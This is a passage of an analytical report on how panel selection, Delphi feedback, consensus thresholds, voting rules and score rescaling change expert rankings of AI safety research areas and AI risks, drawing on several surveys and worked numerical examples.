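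Self-selection also decided which areas could appear at all. These are the 29 that had too few raters:

| Category | Areas without a rank |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 6 |
| Ethics | 5 of 5 |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 |
| Accountability | 4 of 4 |
| Safety of systems other than language models | 4 of 4 |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 4 of 7 |
| Domain-specific evaluations | 1 of 4 |

The organisers noticed gaps during the survey and invited 45 more specialists in underrepresented categories, but this did not fill them. The gaps are not random, since 84% of the 43 respondents who described themselves worked in machine learning or computer science and only 7% in policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this mix may have favoured topics popular in machine learning over topics such as privacy and fairness. A missing rank is not evidence about an area's merit, so a government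 planning a programme on auditing AI systems would find nothing in the list for or against it.

An older survey offers a rough check on the areas that did get a rank. In 2024 the company AE Studio asked roughly 125 self-identified alignment researchers how promising they found various research directions. They favoured evaluations and interpretability, and were least excited by theoretical work such as provably safe architectures. IAPS respondents also placed evaluations near the top and most theory low down, but they were less keen on interpretability. Validating interpretability methods ranked 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours, ranked 60th. The two surveys divided the field differently, so this contrast may be due to how the areas were listed as much as to who was asked.

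The panels' agreement about evaluations and theory is some evidence that the broad order does not depend on one panel, though that evidence would be stronger if the panels were clearly independent. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and one reader suspected that the respondents were more junior than the phrase "alignment researcher" implies. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most were therefore active in the field, but they may not have been typical of it.

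### Panels with different leanings

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. Respondents rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They agreed most strongly on scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for them. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

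That slightly negative average combined two groups with opposing views. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The sign of the average therefore depended on the size of each group. If more people who expected early arrival had attended, the average could have been positive even with the same views within each group.

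Attendees could also name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. This is consistent with the IAPS results, because that survey compared technical areas with one another and left out policy work. A high rank in a technical survey therefore doesn't show how the same work would compare with everything else a funder could support.

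One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook, given them influential memos to read and then presented the results as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one cluster of views, but thought this fair for an event on existential risk. The organiser also said that attendees' votes had determined which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. If so, the memos would have had less influence on the results, but the complaint about the guest list would remain unanswered.

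Polls published by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) in 2026 allow a direct comparison of two groups. CaML, which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone could vote. Averages could range from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

One statement was that, at the margin, AI work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. The panel averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2, so a ranking of the two causes would have reversed. The panel's standard deviation was 3.2, which gives a standard error of 3.2/√14, or about 0.9, so its average could easily differ from zero by chance. The gap of 2.4 between the groups is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about 2.6 standard errors if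 the statement drew a typical number of community votes. But it was the largest gap among the 14 statements, so chance probably inflated it.

The panel's makeup is a more likely explanation. CaML had told forum readers that a panel of alignment researchers had already taken the survey. In response to the results, a reader named Howie Lempel wrote that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two others focused on suffering. He argued that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on those subjects. CaML accepted the criticism and offered to put the caveat at the top of its post, but added that people who had thought deeply about s-risks were useful on the panel. That is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't make the panel's average representative of alignment researchers in general.

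The groups also differed on a question more directly related to a research agenda. In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was nearly neutral, averaging +0.4. Someone who expects the tools to fail against deception has less reason to rank interpretability highly. However, several respondents interpreted the statements differently, and one critic wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about what the words mean.

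*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the beliefs behind such differences. The table shows average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
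| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Experts who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

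The data fit that explanation but do not establish it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and the correlations are weak, between about 0.1 and 0.3 in size for most beliefs. Reading a short passage about AI risk partway through the survey had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. Only ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship programme.

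Field did not ask anyone to rank research areas, but the beliefs in the table are relevant to how people would rank them. A person who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to give a high importance score to research on controlling systems that resist oversight. Raters need to know an area to judge it, so a survey that recruits well-informed raters will probably also recruit more worried ones. Organisers cannot remove this link by choosing a different panel, but they can ask raters how they view the risks and report the scores separately for people with different views.

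### Experts' scores and other people's weights

A panel can influence a ranking through the weights as well as the scores. In the CHNRI method, experts score the research ideas, and a wider group of stakeholders, such as patients, health workers and members of the public, can set the weights on the criteria. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016) reviewed 50 exercises and found that 38 had not consulted stakeholders.

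An international network of researchers, policymakers and health practitioners put the most weight on reducing disease, people at a child-health conference favoured deliverability, and a group in South Africa favoured equity. But changing the weights made little difference in the two exercises that reported a clear comparison. In South Africa the order changed somewhat but the same 20 ideas stayed on top, and in India the top 15 did not change.

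Those results offer limited reassurance because the method keeps the weights close together. Each stakeholder ranks the five criteria from 1 to 5, and a criterion's weight is 3 divided by its average rank. If stakeholders disagree completely, every criterion has an average rank of 3 and all the weights are equal. The South African group felt strongly about equity but still gave it only 25% of the total weight, while the least valued criterion got 16%. The exercises therefore tested only small changes in the weights, and a single funder with firm views might weight the criteria much less equally.

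A much larger group produced even more equal weights. In *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2019) asked 1,051 people from 73 countries to rate the importance of 15 criteria from 0 to 5. Answers differed between world regions on 13 criteria, and between people with and without a health background on 11. These differences were statistically significant, but not necessarily large. If weights are proportional to the average ratings, each of the five original CHNRI criteria gets between 19% and 21% of their combined weight in every region. People usually rate everything as important when they can, which is one more reason to ask them about trade-offs instead.

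The experts' scores varied much more between groups than the stakeholders' weights did. In the newborn-health exercise, the 53 experts based in high-income countries and the 38 based in low- and middle-income countries shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. Researchers and non-researchers shared ten. Some of this gap is chance, since each subgroup was smaller than the full panel. All four subgroups still ranked the same idea first, so a clear first choice can stay first even when a change of panel replaces more than half of the top 20.

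*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* presents the resampling work as an attempt to answer critics who said that another group of experts would produce a substantially different ranking. The bootstrap resamples the same 91 people, so it addresses that objection only for groups from the same population. The split by country income suggests that the critics were partly right.

### What a more reliable panel would take

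If four raters score an area, and their ratings average 4.25 with a variance of 0.5 on each of the two IAPS criteria, the area's promise score has a standard error of about 2.1. That is as large as the gap in scores between 10th and 20th place. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 72 raters for that area alone. Doing the same for all 105 areas would take roughly 7,600 assessments, compared with the 546 that the IAPS survey collected.

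A shorter list would give more precise scores for the same effort. If the 546 assessments were spread over 20 areas, each area would have about 27 raters and a standard error of about 0.8. Organisers could use a quick survey to discard areas that clearly belong in the lower half, then ask a larger panel to score the rest. Areas with too few ratings should also go to the larger panel, since there isn't enough evidence to place them in the lower half.

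Everyone should also score a few common areas, so that analysts can estimate how generous each rater is and adjust for it, as the NeurIPS organisers did with reviewers. This would correct for raters who give high scores to everything, but not for those who favour their own specialism.

Choosing a panel means deciding whose judgement should count, and surveying more people doesn't remove that decision. A philanthropic funder might reasonably want the views of people who take existential risk seriously, while a public agency may also need to hear from privacy researchers and the people whom AI systems affect. Both would learn more from separate rankings for each group than from one average. A research area that ranks high in every group is a safer choice than one whose overall rank depends on how many of its supporters answered the survey.

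## Does a Delphi process produce a more stable ranking?

Respondents to the IAPS survey rated each area once. Some of their disagreement may have been avoidable, for example where two raters read a description differently or only one of them knew about a recent result. The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, is meant to reduce such differences. Experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers between rounds. This usually narrows disagreement within a panel, but there is much less evidence that it makes separate panels agree with each other.

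### How the method works

A typical Delphi study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write a list of items to rate.
2. Each expert rates the items alone, often with written reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary, such as the median and spread of the ratings, with anonymous comments.
4. The experts rate the items again and may keep or change their answers.
5. The organisers repeat the feedback and rating until they reach a planned number of rounds or a stopping rule, then report the final ratings.

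Many studies use a "modified" Delphi, which adds a discussion. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous or forceful colleague. Saeri and colleagues explain that the feedback should remove only the disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions, leaving real disagreement in place.

### Agreement, settled answers and replication

Calling a Delphi result stable could mean that the panel's members agree, that their answers have stopped changing between rounds, or that a separate panel reached the same result. Only a comparison with a separate panel can show whether the ranking depends on who took part.

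Kendall's W measures how far a panel's members agree on an order. Each of *m* raters ranks *n* items, and the analyst adds up the ranks that each item receives. The formula is:

W = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

*S* measures how far apart the rank sums are. It is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank sum and the average rank sum. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the rank sums are equal.

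Suppose three raters rank four areas as J, K, L, M; J, L, K, M; and K, J, L, M. The rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 7.5, so *S* is 35 and W is 420/540, or 0.78. W is high even though the raters disagree about first place, largely because all three put M last.

W also doesn't measure whether another panel would produce the same ranking. If every member of a panel shares one outlook, W will be close to 1, but a second panel with a different outlook could reverse the ranking and also have a W close to 1.

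Organisers of most Delphi studies do not ask for full rankings. They set a threshold for each item and report "consensus" when the ratings pass it, but the thresholds differ widely. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, required more than two-thirds of a panel to rate an item above 3 out of 5. *Development and validation of a questionnaire for assessing parents' health literacy* used a threshold of 85% rating an item 4 or 5. *Diagnosis, evaluation, and management of cognitive disorders in Parkinson's disease* required a median above 4 and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) below 1. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it.

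The next table applies the four rules to one invented set of ratings, in which nine people answer 5, six answer 4, three answer 3 and two answer 1.

| Rule | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds rate the item above 3 | 75% | Yes |
| 85% rate the item 4 or 5 | 75% | No |
| Median above 4, interquartile range below 1 | Median 4, range above 1 | No |
| 90% within one point of the median, more than 60% on it | 90% and 30% | No |

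A claim of consensus therefore means little unless the study states how it defined consensus. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares earlier reviews of Delphi studies and found that, depending on the review, between 73.5% and 83.3% of studies gave a definition in the article.

Some organisers also check whether answers have stopped changing between rounds. In *Peri‐operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery*, 32 of 44 statements reached strong consensus, and for nearly all of these the level of agreement changed by less than 10% between the second and third rounds. In *Developing the quality evaluation index system of digital textbooks for physical education*, the organisers used consistency with the previous round as their stopping rule and stopped after the second round, when W among the 15 experts was 0.72. Stable answers are a good reason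 to stop surveying a panel, but they don't show whether a different panel would agree.

### What happened when four panels ran the same Delphi

Khodyakov and colleagues tested replication directly. They asked 119 researchers and practitioners who work on improving health care quality which of 11 features were important to the definition of "continuous quality improvement". They randomly assigned the participants to two small panels of 19 and 21 people and two large ones of 39 and 40, balancing researchers and practitioners across the panels. All four panels followed the same online procedure. Panelists rated the features, saw their panel's medians and discussed them anonymously for a week, then rated the features again.

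Khodyakov and colleagues could compare disagreement within panels in 43 cases, each one panel's ratings of one feature, and it fell in 36 of them. Agreement between the panels was much weaker. Kappa, which is 0 when panels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.36 across all four panels, 0.38 between the two large ones and 0.24 between the two small ones. All four panels gave the same verdict on only five features, rating three as important and two as not important.

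The authors had decided in advance that a kappa above 0.2 would be acceptable, and they recommended further discussion of the features on which the panels split. That is reasonable for a definition, where contested features can be settled later, but it would suit a funder less well, because the panels disagreed even though random assignment had made them as alike as separate panels can be. One small panel and one large panel matched on all 11 features, so anyone who had run only those two would have concluded that the method replicates perfectly.

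The published figures also show that the panels agreed less after discussion than before, a comparison the study does not make. All four panels gave the same verdict on seven features in the first round and on five after discussion. One panel has no first-round figure for one feature. On the other ten, average agreement between pairs of panels fell from 83% of verdicts to 73%.

The drop is too small to show that discussion made the panels disagree more with each other. The small panels finished with only ten people each, and a few verdicts were exactly at the two-thirds threshold. But there is no sign that agreement between the panels grew as agreement within them did.

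### Did the experts learn or conform?

A panel's ratings can converge without becoming more reliable. Suppose two panels of 16 people come from one population, in which ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each panel's average has a standard error of 1/√16, or 0.25, so the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

Now suppose everyone moves halfway towards the average of their own panel. The spread within each panel halves, but the difference between the panels' averages stays the same. A standard error calculated from the final ratings would be 0.125, half the correct figure. If everyone moved all the way to the average, the calculated error would be zero, even though a second panel could still give a different answer. It is therefore safer to estimate sampling error from the first-round ratings, which the experts give before they have influenced one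 another.

If members learn relevant facts from the feedback, the panels' averages should shift towards the same value, so the panels should agree more after discussion than before. The four health panels did not, which fits conformity better than learning. But each panel had its own discussion, so the panels may have learned different things. Many of the features were also matters of definition, on which there may have been few facts to learn.

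One discussion shows how hard it is to separate the two from within the process. Members of one of the large panels debated whether using evidence was important to the definition. Khodyakov and colleagues print seven of the comments. In four, panel members said that using evidence was not essential, because evidence is sometimes missing and improvement still has to happen. In two, they disagreed. Yet the share of the panel that rated using evidence as important rose from 55% to 72%.

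The panelists did not follow the majority of commenters. They might have found the minority's argument better. They might also have followed the majority of ratings, since more than half the panel had already rated the feature above 3 and everyone could see the median.

*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a scoping review, lists perceived majority opinion among the influences on respondents' judgements, along with their knowledge, interests and values. Rising agreement over several rounds therefore can't show how much the majority influenced respondents. Sempere had the same problem with grant estimates that converged after an hour's discussion. In *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, average agreement rose in all three rounds, which the authors treated as support for the process. They had also rewritten the statements between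 rounds in response to feedback, which may well have improved them but means that the panel in the last round was agreeing with different text.

The form of the feedback also affects the result. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, warns that pooled feedback hides differences between groups and makes the result depend on how many people from each group take part. Suppose 90% of security engineers and 50% of machine-learning academics consider a research area essential, and the threshold is 70%. The area passes only if engineers make up at least half of the panel, and feedback that gives one combined percentage would hide the split. Weighting the groups would help, but the handbook says there is no guidance on how to set the weights.

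Organisers can test how much this matters by randomising the feedback. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013) did so in *Core outcome set development*, where 185 patients and 126 health professionals rated 67 possible outcomes of surgery for oesophageal cancer. Before answering again, some people in each group saw only their own group's ratings, while others saw both groups' ratings. A survey of alignment research could use the same design with groups such as academics and AI company staff. If the final order depended on which feedback people saw, part of the convergence would have come from the procedure.

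### A large Delphi on AI risks

The largest recent Delphi study in a neighbouring field is by Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Its 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

Experts rated severity only for risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge, about eight each on average. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, 34, which is still more than twice as many as rated any area in the IAPS survey.

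Experts received unusually detailed feedback: charts of the ratings, other experts' comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. Some clearly read the comments and resisted them. One dismissed several people's point about responsibility for biased systems as "a mere hand-waving argument". But the summaries also showed experts which way opinion leaned. In a published example about misaligned AI, the summary above a list of 12 comments includes the statement that "skepticism dominates" on whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough.

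The paper and its supplementary files do not report how the ratings changed between rounds or whether different kinds of experts gave different answers, so they don't show what the second and third rounds added. Other researchers may be able to find out from the study's public data, but they would need to allow for two features of the design that can make answers look more settled than they are. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds, so someone who clicked through without thinking would appear to have a settled view. A fifth of the panel also left before the end, and if people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the panel's answers would converge even if nobody changed their mind.

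For consensus, the main text requires more than 60% of answers to fall on the median, but the supplement gives the figure as 50%. Saeri and colleagues applied the rule to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They found consensus in 81% of cases where the median for vulnerability was 5, the top of the scale, but in only 14% where it was 3. The rule may explain part of this difference. A median of 5 requires about half the panel to answer 5, so the 50% condition is met almost automatically, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half the panel to answer 3. The requirement to be within one point of the median has the opposite effect, because it allows three answers when the median is 3 but only two when it is 5.

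The Delphi process had no consensus rule for severity. Its ranking of risks by severity is an average of views that still differed after three rounds, most on the chance of catastrophe.

### One set of answers, several orders

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A risk's mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from the lowest level to the highest, produce a mean severity of 2.55.

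A hypothetical second risk with probabilities of 40%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 20% also has a mean of 2.55. Its chance of catastrophe is four times as high as the first risk's, but its chance of at least "substantial" harm is lower, at 45% against 50%.

The table shows how much this matters for the five risks with the highest mean severity. The "business as usual" figures assume that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections, and the last column assumes that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

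| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less |

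The ranking by mean severity is almost meaningless, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. False information, which about 71 experts rated, came fifth. It would have come first if two of them had each raised their average rating for it by two points.

The chance of catastrophe separates the risks more clearly. Two figures can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, as all five do here. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 8.7 percentage points, about 2.6 standard errors if the estimates are independent, so that gap is probably real. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is only about 1.4 standard errors. If experts moved towards one another between rounds, all these intervals are too narrow, and the differences are less certain than the standard errors suggest.

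False information also drops out of the top five when risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. Governance failure was at about 14%. Both rank above false information, which can therefore be no higher than seventh. This matters for alignment because misalignment is missing from the headline list of the five most severe risks, but its chance of catastrophe is about level with that of competitive dynamics.

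The better measure depends on how much worse each level is than the one below. Mean severity treats every step as equal, but severe financial harm is defined as starting at $100 million and catastrophic harm at $100 billion. At those lower bounds, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe adds $1 billion of expected loss, ten times as much as a certainty of severe harm. A ranking by expected loss would therefore nearly match a ranking by the chance of catastrophe. MIT's interactive page *Severity Rankings* sorts risks by their catastrophic share unless the user switches to the mean.

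The experts' top concerns give another order. Each expert could choose up to three risks from the full list, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). The published percentages fit a total of about 213 respondents better than 272. If so, only four votes separated second place from fifth.

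Three risks are in the top five by mean severity, by chance of catastrophe with mitigations, and by top concern: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. Each list fills its other two places with different risks:

| Measure | The other two risks in the top five |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | Competitive dynamics, false information |
| Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment |
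| Top concerns | Disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality |

Two random top fives from 24 risks would share about one risk on average, so an overlap of three is well above chance. A reader who wants a short list of serious risks can rely on those three more than on the exact order of any list.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns but 20th by severity. The gap could arise because the raters changed or because the question did. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation has some support, since the scale's ten kinds of harm include financial loss and privacy but not psychological harm, whereas the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. Comparing the overreliance experts' concerns with everyone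 else's would help separate the effect of the panel from that of the question.

### From severe risks to useful research

The study's figures with mitigations come closest to showing what work would achieve. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race, falls from about 17% to 7%, putting it behind at least six other risks. Environmental harm is still at 12%, level with the two highest risks, but its figure is less certain than most because few people rated it.

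A large fall could mean that experts consider a risk tractable, but Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting figures also have more room to fall. Starting figures don't fully explain the differences, because the figure for competitive dynamics falls by about 58% and the figure for dangerous capabilities by about 44%. The experts may also have imagined different policies, since the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid anchoring the experts' answers.

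Even a reliable estimate of the fall would not rank research areas, because the pragmatic efforts that experts had in mind could include regulation or international agreements. A technical research grant, for example, might do nothing to slow a race between companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk is or which mitigations would work, and they propose another Delphi study to assess both.

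Researchers could measure the replicability of such a study with little extra work by randomly dividing its experts into two panels that never see each other's answers. With as many experts as this one had, even the smallest group would have about 17 raters in each panel, more than rated any area in the IAPS survey.

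## Does the rule for combining scores or votes change the order?

Two panels that gave identical answers could still publish different rankings if they used different rules to combine those answers. Suppose nine experts each rank interpretability, monitoring (watching deployed systems for signs of misbehaviour) and theory.

| Number of experts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Interpretability | Monitoring | Theory |
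| 3 | Theory | Monitoring | Interpretability |
| 2 | Monitoring | Theory | Interpretability |

There are several standard ways to count these ballots:

- Plurality counts first choices only.
- A run-off keeps the two areas with the most first choices and gives each ballot to whichever of them it ranks higher.
- The Borda count gives an area one point for every area ranked below it on each ballot.
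- Pairwise majority compares the areas two at a time, and an area that beats all the others wins.

| Rule | Interpretability | Monitoring | Theory | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 4 | 2 | 3 | Interpretability |
| Run-off (votes in the final) | 4 | Eliminated | 5 | Theory |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | Monitoring |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Monitoring |

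Any of the three areas can come first, depending on the rule. Plurality and pairwise majority produce reversed orders (Kendall's tau = −1).

Much of the difference comes from how many points a second place earns. If a first place earns 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place *s*, interpretability gets 4 points, monitoring 2 + 7*s* and theory 3 + 2*s*. Monitoring leads whenever *s* is above 2/7. Plurality voting uses *s* = 0, and the Borda count is equivalent to *s* = 0.5. The value of a second place is therefore another weight, and organisers who ask each expert for a single top priority set it to zero, perhaps without realising it.

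Plurality is hard to defend here because five of the nine experts rank its winner last. Monitoring is the right choice for a funder who wants an area that most experts would prefer to any alternative.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can have every property that people might reasonably want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement. It concerns rules that take rankings from a finite number of people, with ties allowed, and produce a collective order. If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

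- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone ranks one option strictly above another, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

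Pairwise majority fails the second condition. If three experts rank three areas ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which doesn't produce a ranking. The Borda count fails the last condition. If interpretability's four supporters in the invented panel swapped their second and third choices, monitoring would fall from 11 points to 7 while interpretability stayed at 8. Interpretability would overtake monitoring even though nobody had changed their mind about which of the two is better.

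This also lets experts manipulate a Borda count by putting a strong rival to their favourite at the bottom of their ballots, which is a real risk when specialists rank their own fields.

The theorem shows that no rule can satisfy the conditions for all possible ballots, but the conditions may not conflict for a particular set of ballots. It doesn't imply that every ranking is arbitrary or that all rules are equally good. In the invented panel, majorities prefer monitoring to theory and theory to interpretability, with no cycle. The three areas fit on a line with monitoring in the middle, and every expert likes an area less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, such "single-peaked" preferences always give a majority ranking, and the middle voter's favourite comes first.

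The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern, so a Delphi process might make cycles less likely even if the experts still disagree about which area is best.

Arrow's framework also applies when the criteria are the voters. In Critch's table, agent foundations has the highest score for both educational value and 2020 neglect, so it beats every other area on at least two of the three criteria and would win a majority vote. Interpretability has the highest plain total only because adding scores counts the size of its five-point advantage on helpfulness, which a majority vote ignores.

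### Do numerical scores avoid the problem?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, while most published rankings of alignment research use scores, which carry more information. An expert who gives two areas 5 and 4 reports a smaller gap between them than one who gives them 5 and 1, although both put the areas in the same order.

Grades carry enough extra information to escape the theorem. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions rewritten for grades. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. If their thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies. Averaging requires even more consistency between people, because it lets one expert's two-point preference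 cancel another's.

Scores thus replace a logical problem with the empirical question of whether a 4 from one expert means the same as a 4 from another. Suppose a lenient expert gives area E a 5 and area F a 4, while a harsh expert gives F a 2 and area G a 3. E averages 5, and F and G tie on 3. The two experts' scores for F differ by two points. If leniency explains the whole difference, lowering the lenient expert's scores by one and raising the harsh expert's by one gives E 4, F 3 and G 4, which moves G from joint last to joint first.

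However, the two experts may simply disagree about F, and a single shared area cannot separate leniency from opinion.

Subtracting each expert's own average is simpler, but it assumes everyone rated equally good areas. In the IAPS survey, the experts on deep-learning theory gave low scores to all four areas in that field. If one of them had rated only those areas, this correction would move the scores to the middle of the scale and erase a judgement that may well be right.

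If every expert scores the whole list, subtracting each expert's average from their scores cannot change a ranking by mean score, because every area's mean moves by the same amount. Dividing each expert's scores by their spread can change the ranking, because experts who use the full scale no longer have more influence than those who stay near the middle. Converting the scores to ranks removes differences in leniency, but it discards the strength of experts' preferences and makes Arrow's theorem apply again.

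### Mean or median?

Suppose five experts rate areas P and Q from 1 to 5. The table also shows the results with the conversion used in *AI Security Priorities*, which turned ratings of 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 10 and 100.

| | Area P | Area Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | |
| Mean rating | 3.8 | 4.0 | Q |
| Mean after conversion | 40.6 | 10.0 | P |
| Median rating | 3 | 4 | Q |
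| Median after conversion | 1 | 10 | Q |

Changing the numbers that organisers assign to verbal answers can change a ranking by mean, but not a ranking by median if the number of raters is odd and better answers always get higher numbers. The median also limits the influence of a single enthusiastic rater. On the converted scale, one 5 and four 3s would average 20.8, twice Q's score, but the median would still be 1.

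That protection is a serious drawback for a funder of risky research. If the converted numbers describe real differences in value, and the two enthusiasts are as likely to be right as anyone else, P's expected value is about four times Q's. The median doesn't reflect this because the enthusiasts are in the minority.

Medians also produce many ties. The median of an odd number of ratings on a five-point scale is a whole number, so if every IAPS area had an odd number of raters, the product of two medians could take only 14 values, and many of the 76 areas would tie. The mean is usually more useful for a short scale, but organisers should publish the individual ratings so that readers can see whether raters were split.

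### How dropping the weakest area changes the leader

When analysts rescale each criterion so that its worst score becomes 0 and its best becomes 1, much as swing weighting does, dropping a single area can change the result.

In Critch's table, preference learning (training systems to infer what people want) has the lowest total, and eight of the other nine areas dominate it. The next table shows rescaled scores for the two leading areas, newly calculated with and without preference learning on the list.

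| Rescaled score | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Educational value | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2020 neglect, all ten areas | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| **Total, all ten areas** | **2.31** | **2.29** |
| 2020 neglect, without preference learning | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| **Total, without preference learning** | **2.20** | **2.29** |

Interpretability ranks first when preference learning is on the list, but agent foundations ranks first when preference learning is removed. A change in the order of two areas caused by adding or removing a third is called rank reversal.

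Preference learning was the only area with a neglect score of 1. Without it, the lowest score is 3, so the range shrinks from seven points to five, and each point counts for 1/5 instead of 1/7. Agent foundations leads interpretability by two points on neglect, so that lead grows from 0.29 to 0.40.

Rescaling has changed the weights, even though they still look equal. On the original scores, the effective weight on helpfulness falls from 0.294 to 0.263, below the threshold of 2/7 (0.286) at which the two areas swap ranks.

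Removing accountability has the same effect, because it alone sets the bottom of the range for educational value. Agent foundations then leads 2.29 to 2.21. Removing any one of the other six areas leaves both totals unchanged. An organiser who wanted a particular winner could exploit this by adding or dropping areas that nobody would consider funding.

Two methods prevent the reversal. The first is to adjust a criterion's weight when its range changes. If a seven-point range in neglect has a weight of 1, a five-point range should have a weight of 5/7, and interpretability then leads again by 2.03 to 2.00. The second is to fix the end points in advance, for example at 0 and 10 for every criterion. Critch's plain totals do this in effect, so interpretability leads by 20 to 19 whichever other areas are on the list.

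*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) recommends rescaling methods that do not depend on the set of options, such as absolute reference values. *PEJWAK* (Edalatpanah, 2026) also traces a rank reversal in a supplier-selection example to the rescaling of the scores.

### Is rank reversal ever legitimate?

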